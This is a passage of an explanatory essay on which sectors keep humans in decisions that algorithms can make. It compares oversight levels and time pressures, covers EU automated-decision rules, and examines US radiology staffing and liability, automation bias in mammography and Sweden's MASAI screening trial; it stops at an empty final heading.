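# Which sectors can keep humans in decisions that algorithms can make, and why some cannot

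## What full automation means and what pushes a sector towards it

Full automation of a decision means that a machine makes the decision and carries it out without a person looking at the individual case. Trading firms work this way when they buy and sell shares in fractions of a second. Criminal courts do not, although software that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending has been on the market for decades. In many fields between these two, algorithms have matched or beaten trained people at the central task for years. Some of those people still make the decisions, some have been replaced, and others keep a nominal role in which they sign or watch but seldom change the outcome.

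Seven cases cover that range: American radiology, European breast screening, courts, air traffic control, lending, securities trading and missile defence. A few terms and two rough scales make them comparable.

### Tasks, jobs and the steps between help and replacement

Algorithms take over tasks, and a job usually consists of many tasks. A clerk who handles refunds at an online shop reads claims, looks at photographs of damaged goods, decides who gets the money back, phones angry customers and notices when one address has sent in forty claims. If software takes over the refund decisions because it makes them better, she still has the other four tasks. What happens to her job depends partly on which task the software took. Autor and Thompson (2025) argued that the expertise a job demands rises when machines remove its easiest tasks and falls when they remove the hardest. *Faster AI, Uneven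 Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) presents this result alongside experimental evidence on people working with AI.

The steps towards full automation concern only the decision-making. At first the shop gives the clerk an assistive tool that shows the probability that each claim is genuine, say 87%. She can ignore the figure, and she remains responsible for the decision. Next the shop puts a human in the loop. The software drafts a decision to refund or refuse, and the shop pays nothing until the clerk approves. This changes the default, because the draft now stands unless she changes it.

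With a human on the loop, the software pays or refuses claims by itself while the clerk watches the decisions on a screen and can stop a payment before it leaves the bank that evening. If the software settles twenty claims a minute, she has three seconds for each, so she watches for odd patterns instead of checking each case. Under full automation, she may still read a monthly report on the totals, but nobody reviews individual claims.

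Real arrangements mix the steps. The shop might let the software settle every claim under 30 euros and send the rest to the clerk, which fully automates part of the work. Software allowed to issue decisions that no person reviews is an autonomous tool, and medicine has some. In 2018 the American regulator authorised IDx-DR, which checks retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the result. A Berlin company, Vara, is now allowed to do something similar with clearly normal mammograms, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*.

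It is harder to tell from outside which step an organisation has reached. Jadad (2026), in *Leading Across the Spectrum of Human-AI Relationships*, divides the same range into five positions, from decisions that people make alone to decisions that AI makes alone. The most useful is "Minotaur", in which the AI supplies the logic of the decision, while people handle exceptions and hold a formal power to overrule it. He argues that organisations drift into this position as the system improves and people challenge it less, while titles, committees and signatures stay the same. The paper is a conceptual framework without measurements, so it provides terms for describing this drift but little evidence of how often it happens.

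The override rate, the share of cases in which a person departs from the algorithm's recommendation, can be a misleading measure of how carefully that person reviews them. A clerk who handles 400 drafts a day and changes two may be approving the rest without reading them, or she may have checked all 400 and found 398 correct. As a better test, Margondai and colleagues suggest planting known errors among the cases and counting how many the reviewer catches.

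### Two pressures

Competitive pressure is how quickly an organisation loses money, customers or a conflict if it is slower or more expensive than a rival that automates. The shop faces this pressure if customers leave for a competitor that refunds within a minute. Time pressure is how little time a decision allows compared with the time a person needs to make it. Ten seconds is enough for a judgement that takes a person two seconds, but not for one that takes a minute. A human can be in the loop only if the time allowed exceeds the time needed. A human on the loop also needs enough time to notice that something is wrong, understand it and act.

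| Case | Competitive pressure | Time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Radiology, United States | Moderate: practices compete for hospital contracts | Low for most scans, high in emergencies |
| Breast screening, Europe | Low: organised programmes have few rivals | Low: a result can wait for days |
| Courts | Very low: nobody else may try the case | Low: a judge can usually take longer |
| Air traffic control | Very low: one provider handles each stretch of airspace | High: seconds to minutes |
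| Lending | High: borrowers take the quicker or cheaper offer | Low: a person could read the file if the customer would wait |
| Securities trading | Very high: the faster firm gets the trade | Extreme: far below human reaction time |
| Missile defence | Very high: the slower side is hit | Very high: seconds to a few minutes |

These placings are rough, and a single sector can include several kinds of decision. For example, a fund manager who buys shares to keep for ten years does not need to decide quickly.

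The two scales are also less independent than they look in the table, because competition can create time pressure. In securities trading, firms have to act within milliseconds because otherwise a rival will buy the share first. Lenders face a milder version of the same pressure. In both sectors, a rule that binds every competitor could in principle give people more time to decide. In air traffic control and missile defence, the deadline comes from the speed of aircraft or from an enemy's weapon, so a rule can only govern what happens in the time available.

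Neither pressure alone determines whether a sector becomes fully automated. Jadad identifies some forces that work against automation. Institutions that answer to voters tend to keep human decisions visible even when this slows them down, and professions that depend on trust resist arrangements in which the AI dominates. In his account, fear of liability, the legal duty to pay or answer for harm, has a more ambiguous effect, since teams in high-liability work sometimes have a human sign a decision that the machine has in substance made.

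### Five questions for every case

1. How long does a decision allow? The relevant time is what a person needs to form a view of the case, which is longer than the time it takes to press a button.
2. Who gains by automating first? It may be a firm, a public budget, a waiting patient or an enemy, and in some sectors hardly anyone gains by being first.
3. Who pays for an error? A maker of software that has to pay for its mistakes will be more careful about removing the person than one that can leave the bill with the person who signed.
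4. What does the law require of a person? It may require a person to make each decision, to be able to step in, or to look again when someone complains.
5. What does the person add that the machine lacks? This could be information that never reached the software, skill in unusual cases, or someone for the affected person to hold to account.

Keeping a person in the decision often doesn't improve its accuracy. Margondai and colleagues report a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and co-authors of 106 experiments, which compared people and AI working together with whichever of the two did better alone. The combination beat the person by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was the stronger partner, but did worse than the AI by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. Most of the experiments used simple classifiers that predate current models, and their results varied enormously, so the direction of these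 effects is more reliable than their size. If this pattern holds, each improvement in the algorithm makes it harder to justify the human role on grounds of accuracy.

Part of the reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. This includes overlooking a spot on a scan because the software has not marked it. In one experiment that Margondai and colleagues describe, radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. People also make the opposite mistake of discounting correct output, so using reviewers who distrust the software on principle would not solve the problem.

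A person in the process can reassure everyone while correcting very little. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economic research centre in Mannheim, complained in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea". The scholar Ben Green, cited by Margondai and colleagues, examined 41 government policies that required people to oversee algorithms. He concluded that people largely cannot provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies can lend legitimacy to flawed systems.

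### Why headcount and real decisions move apart

The number of people a service employs depends on how many decisions it handles and how many minutes of human work each one takes. Suppose a refund desk settles 1,000 claims a day at six minutes each, which takes 100 hours of work. Software then cuts the time to three minutes. If the number of claims stays the same, the work takes 50 hours and the desk needs only half its clerks. But faster refunds may attract so many new customers that claims rise to 2,500 a day, and then the desk needs 125 hours of work and has to hire.

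Demand elasticity measures how much more of a service people use when it becomes cheaper or faster. With an elasticity of 2, a 10% price cut brings roughly 20% more use. Staff numbers grow only if use rises by a larger factor than human time per decision falls, so if that time halves, use must more than double. Some services can't grow this way, such as criminal sentencing, because people would not commit more crimes if sentencing became cheaper.

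This arithmetic doesn't show who decides. The shop that hired may have more clerks making fewer decisions, if they spend their three minutes clicking through drafts that they never change. Another shop might dismiss half its clerks and leave the rest to settle every disputed claim on their own judgement. Employment statistics have the same limitation. A 2025 study of 25,000 workers in 7,000 Danish workplaces, cited by Margondai and colleagues, found no significant effect of AI chatbots on earnings or recorded hours in any of eleven exposed occupations. The study covered only the first two years of adoption, and payroll data wouldn't show that a clerk had stopped reading the claims in any case.

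### Two European rules

Two provisions of European Union law come up in several of the cases. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes it as a general ban with listed exceptions, such as necessity for a contract or the person's explicit consent; under those two exceptions the person can still demand that a human look at the case. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice applied the article to credit scores that lenders rely on heavily. Article 14 of the AI Act, whose current wording is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers of "high-risk" AI to design systems that people can oversee effectively. Those people must be able to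 understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely with a stop button or something similar. Except for one kind of biometric identification, the article does not require anyone to approve each decision, so a human on the loop can be enough.

The AI Act's duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias may achieve little. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that the Act puts this duty on the companies that provide the software, although the bias also arises from the setting in which people use it. The paper adds that authorities will find awareness hard to enforce.

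Article 14 does not yet bind anyone in medicine, credit or justice. The Act set August 2026 as the start for credit and justice and August 2027 for medical devices, but the technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed both dates. The high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, which include credit and the administration of justice, according to the compliance guide Legiscope. For AI in medical devices they start on 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before those dates come under the duties only if their design changes significantly, although high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. For medical devices, the Commission may also limit particular requirements, including Article 14, where the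 law on devices already gives equal protection.

Article 22 applies today, but it may change. The Commission has proposed to move it away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, a change that EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, opposes. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early draft among the member states dropped the proposal. The member states agreed on their negotiating position for the wider package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and talks between the EU institutions come next.

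The two cases that leave the least time for a decision, share trading and military defence, fall outside both provisions. A share trade is not a decision about a person, and Annex III does not list trading. The AI Act exempts military systems, and the GDPR does not cover national defence. For air traffic control, the Commission must take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes rules under the EU's aviation law.

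## Radiology in the United States: more scans, more radiologists

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He expected deep learning, the method behind modern image recognition, to do the job better within five to ten years. Radiology looked easy to automate because its images were already digital, much of the work consists of spotting patterns, and researchers could score software against known diagnoses. In 2017 a model called CheXNet, trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of certified radiologists, according to Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*.

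The ten years have now passed. Hinton admitted in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, according to the CNN story in GRASP Lab's *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026). He was partly right about the machines. By early 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, had authorized 1,357 devices with AI, 1,041 of them for radiology. But young doctors who took his advice passed up one of the best-paid jobs in American medicine.

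### Places, pay and applicants

New American doctors get their specialist training, called residency, through a national scheme that matches applicants with hospital programmes. In 2026 the scheme offered 1,239 places in diagnostic radiology, the branch that interprets scans, and filled 98% of them, according to its organiser's yearly report, *Results and Data 2026 Main Residency Match* (NRMP, 2026). The table below combines the places that start in the first and second years after medical school. The figures for earlier years come from AuntMinnie (2026), a radiology news site.

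| Year | Places offered | Places filled | Left empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,129 | 1,128 | 1 |
| 2023 | 1,149 | 1,149 | 0 |
| 2024 | 1,162 | 1,158 | 4 |
| 2025 | 1,208 | 1,189 | 19 |
| 2026 | 1,239 | 1,214 | 25 |

Pay has risen too. Mousa puts the average radiologist's income in 2025 at $520,000, about 48% above the 2015 figure. AuntMinnie's *Radiology among top specialties for pay, compensation growth* reports on a survey of full-time physicians by the medical site Medscape, which gives $571,000 for the same year and ranks radiology third among all specialties. Doximity, a professional network for doctors, found that radiologists' pay grew by 6.6% in 2025 and that radiology was the seventh most recruited specialty, according to AuntMinnie's *Interventional radiology tops compensation growth in 2025*. Mousa also reports that vacancy rates are at an all-time high. In a 2023 survey,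 69% of radiologists thought their organisation was short of staff, according to Radiology Business' *‘Understaffing is ubiquitous’ in radiology, according to new ACR/RBMA workforce survey*.

The number of radiologists has grown more slowly than the number of training places. A Yale group counted 34,328 practising radiologists in 2010 and 38,306 in 2022, a rise of 12% (AuntMinnie, *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*). The population grew almost as fast, so the number of radiologists per 100,000 people rose only from 11.1 to 11.5. Training places rose by 33% between 2010 and 2025, but a new place takes years to produce a radiologist, and more radiologists are leaving. The American College of Radiology reports that the share leaving the workforce each year rose from 1.1% in 2014 to 2.5% in 2022.

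The number of scans has grown faster than the number of radiologists. The College's research institute expects the two to grow at roughly the same rate from now on. It projects that if radiologists keep leaving at the present rate and the number of training places doesn't change, the workforce will be 20.9% larger in 2055 than today, while scans will increase by between 17% (for MRI) and 25% (for CT). The shortage would then stay about the same. Radiologists have an interest in people believing in a shortage, but federal workforce analysts also project one, with the country having 90% of the radiologists it needs in 2038. None of these projections assumes that AI will take over the reading of scans, so they aren't evidence that it won't.

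Only the number of applicants has changed in a way that fits Hinton's prediction. In 2026, 1,741 people applied for second-year places in diagnostic radiology, 14% fewer than the 2023 peak of 2,014. RT Medical's *U.S. Radiology Training Programs Offer More Positions Than Ever* (2026) reports that the Baltimore radiologist Francis Deng thinks uncertainty about AI may explain part of the fall. An older survey at 32 American medical schools gives this some support. It found that AI had deterred one-sixth of the students who would otherwise have made radiology their first choice, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI deters one sixth of medical students from pursuing radiology survey finds*.

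The fall in radiology applicants looks less dramatic in data from APDR, the association of people who run radiology training programmes. The fall is specific to radiology, since applicants to all specialties fell by only about 2% between 2023 and 2026, but 2023 was an unusually good year for recruitment. Programmes had 64 radiology places for every 100 applicants in 2020, and the association expected 61 or 62 for 2026. A smaller field mostly means better odds for each applicant. Deng estimated that 81% got a place in 2025, against 67% in 2023 (Radiology Business' *Match Day 2025* (2025)). Hinton's advice still circulates. *The Grouser in the Radiology Reading Room* (Postal, 2026) describes a senior radiologist who argued online that hospitals should stop accepting trainees because AI would outcompete them before they graduated. Most of the radiologists who replied laughed it off.

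### One tool, one finding

Most radiology software looks for one finding in one kind of image. One model might check a chest CT scan for lung nodules, and a different model would have to check the same scan for broken ribs. Hospitals can buy platforms that run dozens of these models together, but the platforms produce a list of separate answers. Coverage is also uneven. Mousa reports that stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of the models but only a minority of the scans American hospitals perform.

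This limits replacement much more than assistance. A radiologist who calls a scan normal is vouching for everything on it, including problems that nobody suspected when the patient came in. Software that checks for three conditions can't do that, however accurate it is, so somebody still has to look at the whole image. Software has come closest to working alone in screening mammography, where the only question is whether there are signs of breast cancer.

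Narrow tools can add work. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford University's centre for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that software for detection and triage (sorting scans by urgency) can slow radiologists down because they have to track down every detection and decide whether it is real. That fits the modest uptake. Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that 48% of radiologists used any AI, and a 2025 survey in which only 19% of those who had begun trying or using it reported a high degree of success.

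The narrowness of the tools largely explains why software took over so little reading of scans in the past decade. It is a poor basis for predicting the next decade, because companies have now built models that draft a report on a whole image.

Another explanation is that models lose accuracy on data from outside the hospital where they were trained, by up to 20 percentage points according to Mousa. Scanners and record-keeping differ between hospitals, and a model can learn to treat one hospital's quirks as signs of disease. Developers often don't find out in time. Of the models that reported their number of test sites in 2024, 38% had been tested on data from only one hospital. Training sets also tend to leave out the dark, blurred or ambiguous images that are common in daily practice. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding because they leave bright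 streaks on the image.

Better engineering can deal with much of this. Developers can train on images from many hospitals, and a hospital can test a model on its own patients before relying on it. Both take time and money, and a retrained model needs new FDA approval, which is partly why products on the market lag behind the best research. The accuracy problem therefore gives a hospital good reason to keep a radiologist on each scan this year, but it is weak evidence that the hospital always will.

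### The rest of the job and the demand for scans

Researchers who followed staff radiologists at three hospitals in 2012 found that they spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest supervising examinations, talking to the doctors who had ordered them and sometimes to patients, teaching, and checking whether doctors had ordered the right scan. Mousa takes this to mean that radiologists could shift to other work if software did more of the reading.

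If software took over all the reading, which is 36% of radiologists' work, and the number of scans stayed the same, the remaining work would need 64 radiologists for every 100 employed before. Hospitals would have to order 56% more scans to keep all 100 busy.

The 36% figure is probably too low for many radiologists today. A reader who commented on Mousa's article pointed out that the 2012 study covered only hospital staff, and that many radiologists now work entirely from home, reading images all day with hardly any contact with patients or colleagues. The comment gives no figures, but a pay consultant whom AuntMinnie cites also points to the growth of remote radiology work. Radiologists at home can still phone surgeons, but if a radiologist spends 90% of her day on images, the rest of her job gives her very little protection from software that can read them.

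Whether radiologists keep their jobs then depends on demand, and American radiology provides a historical example. In the early 2000s hospitals replaced film with digital images. At Vancouver General Hospital in Canada, the switch raised radiologists' productivity by 27% for ordinary X-rays and 98% for CT within a year. In the United States the typical wait for an X-ray report fell from 76 hours to 38 for patients sent home from the emergency department, and from 84 hours to 35 for patients admitted to the hospital. Doctors responded by ordering more scans. Between 2000 and 2008 the number of scans per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60%, mostly because each visit to a doctor led to more imaging. Whole-body CT, which doctors had reserved for the worst accident victims, became common. According to Mousa, no radiologists lost their jobs.

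This is demand elasticity with waiting time in place of price. It is hard to say how much of the 60% rise came from faster results, because scanners were also getting quicker and better in those years. The productivity figures come from one Canadian hospital and the demand figures from the United States, so they are not directly comparable. Still, a 60% rise in demand would be roughly twice what is needed to offset the productivity gain on X-rays, but not enough to offset the gain on CT.

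The growth in scans over the past decade comes chiefly from an ageing population and doctors who order more scans per patient. In the CNN story, a researcher at Georgetown University credits AI with "increasing demand" for radiologists' services, but radiology has not become faster. Waiting times for the results of outpatient scans more than doubled between 2014 and 2023, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). If AI had caused a boom in scans by speeding up the results, waiting times should have fallen. If AI did speed up radiologists' work, elastic demand is a reason to expect that they would stay busy, and for now the backlog of unread scans alone would absorb a good part of the time saved.

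### Who has to sign

The FDA sorts imaging software into two categories. The first is assistive and triage tools, which mark suspicious spots or move urgent scans to the top of the radiologist's list. A licensed physician must still read the scan and sign the report. To sell such a tool, a company only has to show that the tool performs as well as one already on the market.

The second lane is for autonomous tools, whose results go out without a physician reading the image. The FDA sets a much higher standard here because a hidden defect could harm thousands of patients before anybody noticed, whereas in the first lane the radiologist is supposed to catch it. The company must prove that the software will decline any image it can't handle, such as one that is blurred or comes from an unusual scanner.

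IDx-DR, a retinal test that the FDA authorised in 2018, is an example of what it takes to pass the agency's review. It analyses photographs of the eye, so it isn't radiology in the usual sense, but the FDA applied the same reasoning to it as to radiology software.

- The patient must be an adult whom no doctor has already diagnosed with diabetic retinopathy, the eye disease that the test looks for.
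- There must be two photographs of the back of the eye, centred on the macula (the area of sharpest vision), with at least 1,000 by 1,000 pixels each.
- If glare, a small pupil or poor focus spoils the picture, the software must stop and refer the patient to an eye specialist.

These conditions reduce an open-ended medical judgement to one question about a standard image of a fairly predictable patient. Few scans in a hospital's queue meet them. An abdominal CT, for example, may be ordered for almost any patient, for many different reasons, and may show a wide range of problems.

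The rules on sale and payment also help keep radiologists in the decision. Imaging software generally comes with an FDA label that restricts it to trained clinicians, so a patient can't run her own scan through it and take the result to a surgeon. Payment rules matter more, because the customer that might replace radiologists is a hospital, not a patient. American insurers pay mainly for a physician's work, and few imaging tools have their own billing code. A hospital that adds AI to a radiologist's reading usually earns nothing extra, and one that let the software read alone would have to negotiate an exception before it could charge for the reading.

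Liability also gives hospitals a reason to keep radiologists signing reports. Diagnostic errors account for about a third of American malpractice payouts, and radiologists are frequent defendants. Insurers fear that one faulty program could injure many patients in the same way at the same time, a worse risk for them than a single careless doctor. Mousa quotes contract language that she describes as standard: "no indemnity is afforded for diagnoses generated autonomously by software". The insurer Berkley sells a clause called "Absolute AI Exclusion". A hospital with such a policy that let software sign reports would have to pay any claims over missed tumours itself.

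Insurers' reluctance need not be permanent, and Digital Diagnostics, the maker of IDx-DR, has found a way around it. The company carries product liability insurance and promises to reimburse a clinic for harm caused by the algorithm's mistakes if the clinic has followed the FDA's conditions. A company can make that promise when the conditions are narrow enough for it to know its error rate. Makers of ordinary radiology software, by contrast, disclaim responsibility for the diagnosis, according to Seth in *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*.

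### Computer-aided mammography

Keeping a radiologist on every scan is supposed to protect patients from the software's errors. The United States has already tried this with mammograms. In the 1990s companies developed programs that marked suspicious areas, and in trials radiologists who used them were more accurate than those who worked alone. The FDA approved the technology in 1998, and Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people, began paying about $7 extra per screening mammogram for it in 2001. By 2010 radiologists used it on roughly 74% of US mammograms.

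The software did not work. Researchers analysed 430,000 screening mammograms taken between 1998 and 2002 from 200,000 women at 43 clinics, seven of which had adopted the software. At those seven, doctors carried out 20% more biopsies, in which they remove tissue for testing, but found no more cancers than before. Mousa also describes pooled research that compared the software with a second human reader. With the software, doctors called back 10% more women without finding more cancers, while the second reader found more cancers and slightly reduced callbacks. In 2018 Medicare stopped paying extra for use of the software.

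Some of this failure would have occurred without automation bias, because the programs marked a great many harmless spots, and following them up would produce extra biopsies even if every doctor judged each mark sensibly. Better evidence of automation bias comes from a 2004 experiment in which 20 breast screening specialists read a set of mammograms with the software's marks and another group read the same films without them. The specialists with the marks found barely half of the cancers, and the other group found 68%. The gap was widest for cancers that the software had missed, so many of the readers seem to have taken an unmarked film for a clean one. The two groups consisted of different people, which may explain part of the gap but hardly explains why it was widest for those cancers.

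Today's software is far better, but the bias remains. In the summer of 2026, Ridley pointed to a new study in *Week in Review* of radiologists who read mammograms with AI. Their performance dropped significantly after false-negative results, in which the AI had missed an abnormality. This agrees with the earlier experiment, in which wrong suggestions sharply reduced radiologists' accuracy.

Such results may not carry over to the clinic. Another study that Mousa cites compared the performance of 27 mammography readers on a standard test set and on real screening films, and found practically no relation between the two. She thinks doctors rely on software more in daily practice than in a laboratory. If so, the experiments would understate the problem.

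Better software may also make it harder to stay alert. In Knowable Magazine (2026), Langlotz gives the example of an AI that finds 95% of lung nodules while radiologists find 90%. He argues that radiologists should still read the scans because they will find some of the 5% that the AI missed. If the two made their mistakes independently, together they would miss only one nodule in 200. But the radiologist would have to search each scan as if the AI weren't there, even after hundreds of scans on which it was right. Nina Kottler, the chief medical AI officer of Mosaic Clinical Technologies, suggests tracking how often each radiologist agrees with the software and having a colleague talk to anyone who accepts 99 results out of 100 from a tool that is 95% accurate. The suggestion is sensible and inexpensive, but it only catches people who agree too often and can't show whether radiologists disagree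 with the software on the right scans.

### The dispute over Mitchell Katz

On 25 March 2026 Mitchell Katz, who runs NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the country, told a New York business forum that "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" if hospitals took on the regulatory challenge. Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace* reports that he had breast screening in mind first, with AI reading every mammogram and radiologists looking only at those it found abnormal. He asked the other hospital chiefs on the panel why they shouldn't press New York State to change its rules.

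Two of them were sympathetic. Sandra Scott, who heads a small Brooklyn hospital with tight finances, said it would be a "game-changer". David Lubarsky of the Westchester Medical Center Health Network said that when his system's AI calls a mammogram negative in a woman who isn't at high risk, it is wrong only about three times in 10,000. But most women screened don't have cancer, so a negative result is nearly always right whoever gives it. Three misses would be 6% of the cancers if 50 women in 10,000 had the disease, and 20% if only 15 did.

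Radiologists were furious. Mohammed Suhail, who practises in San Diego, said that readings by AI alone would immediately lead to "patient harm and death". Jack Brunner, the head of radiology for Los Angeles County's public health system, objected on financial grounds at a conference in April, which AuntMinnie's *ARRS* covered. He said that radiologists account for less than 1% of his system's $9.2 billion budget, and that the system is heading for a $1.2 billion deficit. Replacing all of them would therefore save at most $92 million a year, less than 8% of the deficit. Brunner concluded, correctly, that this would not rescue the system's finances, though it would still be a useful saving.

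His figure does help explain why American hospitals have been slow to cut radiologists. A hospital that cut its radiology staff before its rivals did would gain little and would risk lawsuits and a revolt among its doctors. The pressure may be greater on private radiology groups, for which radiologists' pay is presumably the largest cost. These groups are also growing. According to the American College of Radiology, the average practice with radiologists had 9.7 of them in 2014 and 17.9 in 2023. A large group can more easily afford to test software and negotiate with insurers.

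Rishi Seth, a radiologist who works for the radiology software company Rad AI, replied to Katz that removing the physician shifts the risk onto patients, because nobody is then clearly accountable for a wrong result. He also said that current AI can detect things but lacks the judgement to decide what a finding implies for a patient with a particular history. Yet he thinks it "highly likely" that AI will one day read scans on its own, once there is broad testing, clear regulation and a system of accountability. He and Katz therefore disagree mainly about timing, and about whether these conditions are safeguards or obstacles.

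Everyone in this dispute has money at stake. The hospital chiefs have their budgets, the radiologists have their incomes, and Seth's employer sells tools to the radiologists Katz would like to replace. Katz has a good case for normal screening mammograms. Vara already has permission to clear some of them without a radiologist in Europe, which suggests that American rules and insurance are a large part of what prevents this in New York. Katz is wrong about most other scans for now, because hospitals have no tool that can reliably read everything on an abdominal CT. Changing the law would not give them one, and insurers would still have to be willing to cover it. Screening mammograms are only part of what radiologists read, so Katz's "a great deal of radiologists" was an exaggeration.

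### Software that drafts the report

Newer software drafts text for the radiologist's report, whereas earlier tools each looked for a single finding. In June 2026 Aidoc announced that the FDA had given a breakthrough device designation to First Read, which examines a chest X-ray and writes preliminary text for the report. In November Harrison.ai received the same designation for software that drafts a report from the current image, earlier images and the patient's history.

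The FDA's Breakthrough Device designation gives a company closer contact with the agency while it develops a promising device, but it doesn't allow the company to sell the device. Harrison.ai's product is still for investigational use only. According to the company's announcement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), only 16% of devices with the designation have received marketing authorisation. Neither company proposes removing the radiologist. Harrison.ai's design keeps a human in the loop, since a radiologist reviews, edits and approves every report.

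Even so, it could change the job more than a thousand single-finding tools have. In a pilot study by the company, radiologists who saw a draft finished their reports 49% faster. If a similar saving held up in practice, it would free about 18% of the working time of a radiologist who spends 36% of her day on images, and close to half the time of one who reads from home all day. It would then be unclear, as it was when radiology switched from film twenty years ago, whether doctors would order enough extra scans to fill the time.

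Harrison.ai also reports that its drafts contained 63% of the abnormalities that radiologists had missed when reading alone. The company measured this benefit of a second reader itself. The older mammography software also looked good at this stage, but its problem appeared only in ordinary clinics, where films without marks reassured people who should have kept looking. A fluent report that omits a finding could easily do the same.

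## Breast screening in Europe: the first mammograms cleared without a radiologist

In the United States, one person usually reads each mammogram, so if software replaced that reader, no person would read it. Most European screening programmes use two readers, and several have already given part of the reading to software. Since September 2026 they have also been able to buy software that is allowed to clear a mammogram without a radiologist looking at it.

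### Two readers and too few radiologists

In organised screening, a public programme invites all women in an age group for a mammogram at regular intervals, whether or not they have symptoms. Taxes or statutory health insurance normally pay for it. Sweden, for example, invites women aged 40 to 74 every 18 to 24 months.

In Germany two radiologists read each woman's images independently. If either finds something suspicious, both discuss it with a head radiologist at a consensus conference, and the programme recalls the woman for further tests if the suspicion remains. European guidelines recommend double reading because it finds more cancers, but the gain is small. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that put it at 0.44 cancers per 1,000 women, or about one extra cancer for every 2,300 extra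 readings.

About 97% of screening mammograms are normal, according to Vara, so radiologists spend most of their screening time reading normal scans. Many countries have too few breast radiologists, and the workload is growing because programmes are widening their age limits. G-BA's *Beschlussentwurf des Gemeinsamen Bundesausschusses über eine Änderung der Krebsfrüherkennungs-Richtlinie (KFE-RL)* (2026), a draft decision by the committee that determines what German statutory insurers cover, proposed lowering the starting age from 50 to 45.

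### The MASAI trial

The best evidence on giving some mammograms less human attention comes from MASAI, a randomised trial within the Swedish national programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers at Lund University randomly assigned 105,934 women either to the usual two readers or to reading with AI. In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each examination's cancer risk from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one read the rest. Radiologists saw the score. For scores of 8 to 10, they could also see marks on suspicious spots after first reading the images without them.

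The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening. They are often more aggressive than those found by screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026). The table adds the counts of detected cancers and readings from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues' *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025).

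| Outcome | Reading with AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity: share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity: share of women without cancer whom the programme did not recall | 98.5% | 98.5% |
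| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The AI group needed 44% fewer readings. MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that the new method was not worse than the old one by more than a preset margin, in this case 20% more interval cancers. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower in the AI group, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The method passed narrowly, since the upper limit of 18% was below the 20% margin.

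The result does not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The difference between 82 and 93 cases could easily be due to chance (p=0.41), and the data are also compatible with a true increase of 10%. The ecancer press text *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) nevertheless presented a 12% reduction as a finding. The 20% margin is partly a value judgement, because Lång and colleagues considered the saving in radiologists' work when they chose it. At the control group's rate, a 20% rise would mean about one more interval cancer for every 2,800 women.

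The evidence that reading with AI finds more cancers at screening is much stronger, but it is less clear how much those extra cancers matter. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, while the number of interval cancers fell by only 11. Most of the extra cancers would therefore have been found later, perhaps at the next screening, or would never have harmed the woman. Of the 76, 23 were in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and sometimes never do. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion* that none of the trial's analyses was designed to measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. All the readers worked at one unit in Malmö, most had long experience, and they used one make of mammography machine.

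A radiologist still read every mammogram in MASAI, which is why Jessie Gommers, the first author, said that the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI". But among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, radiologists found only six cancers in the 30,464 who had low risk scores (1 to 7). At 50 examinations an hour, the pace that Lång and colleagues assume, that is about 100 hours of reading for each cancer. If nobody had read those examinations, the group would have needed about a third as many readings as it did, and screening would have missed six of the 244 cancers it found.

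### Replacing one of the two readers

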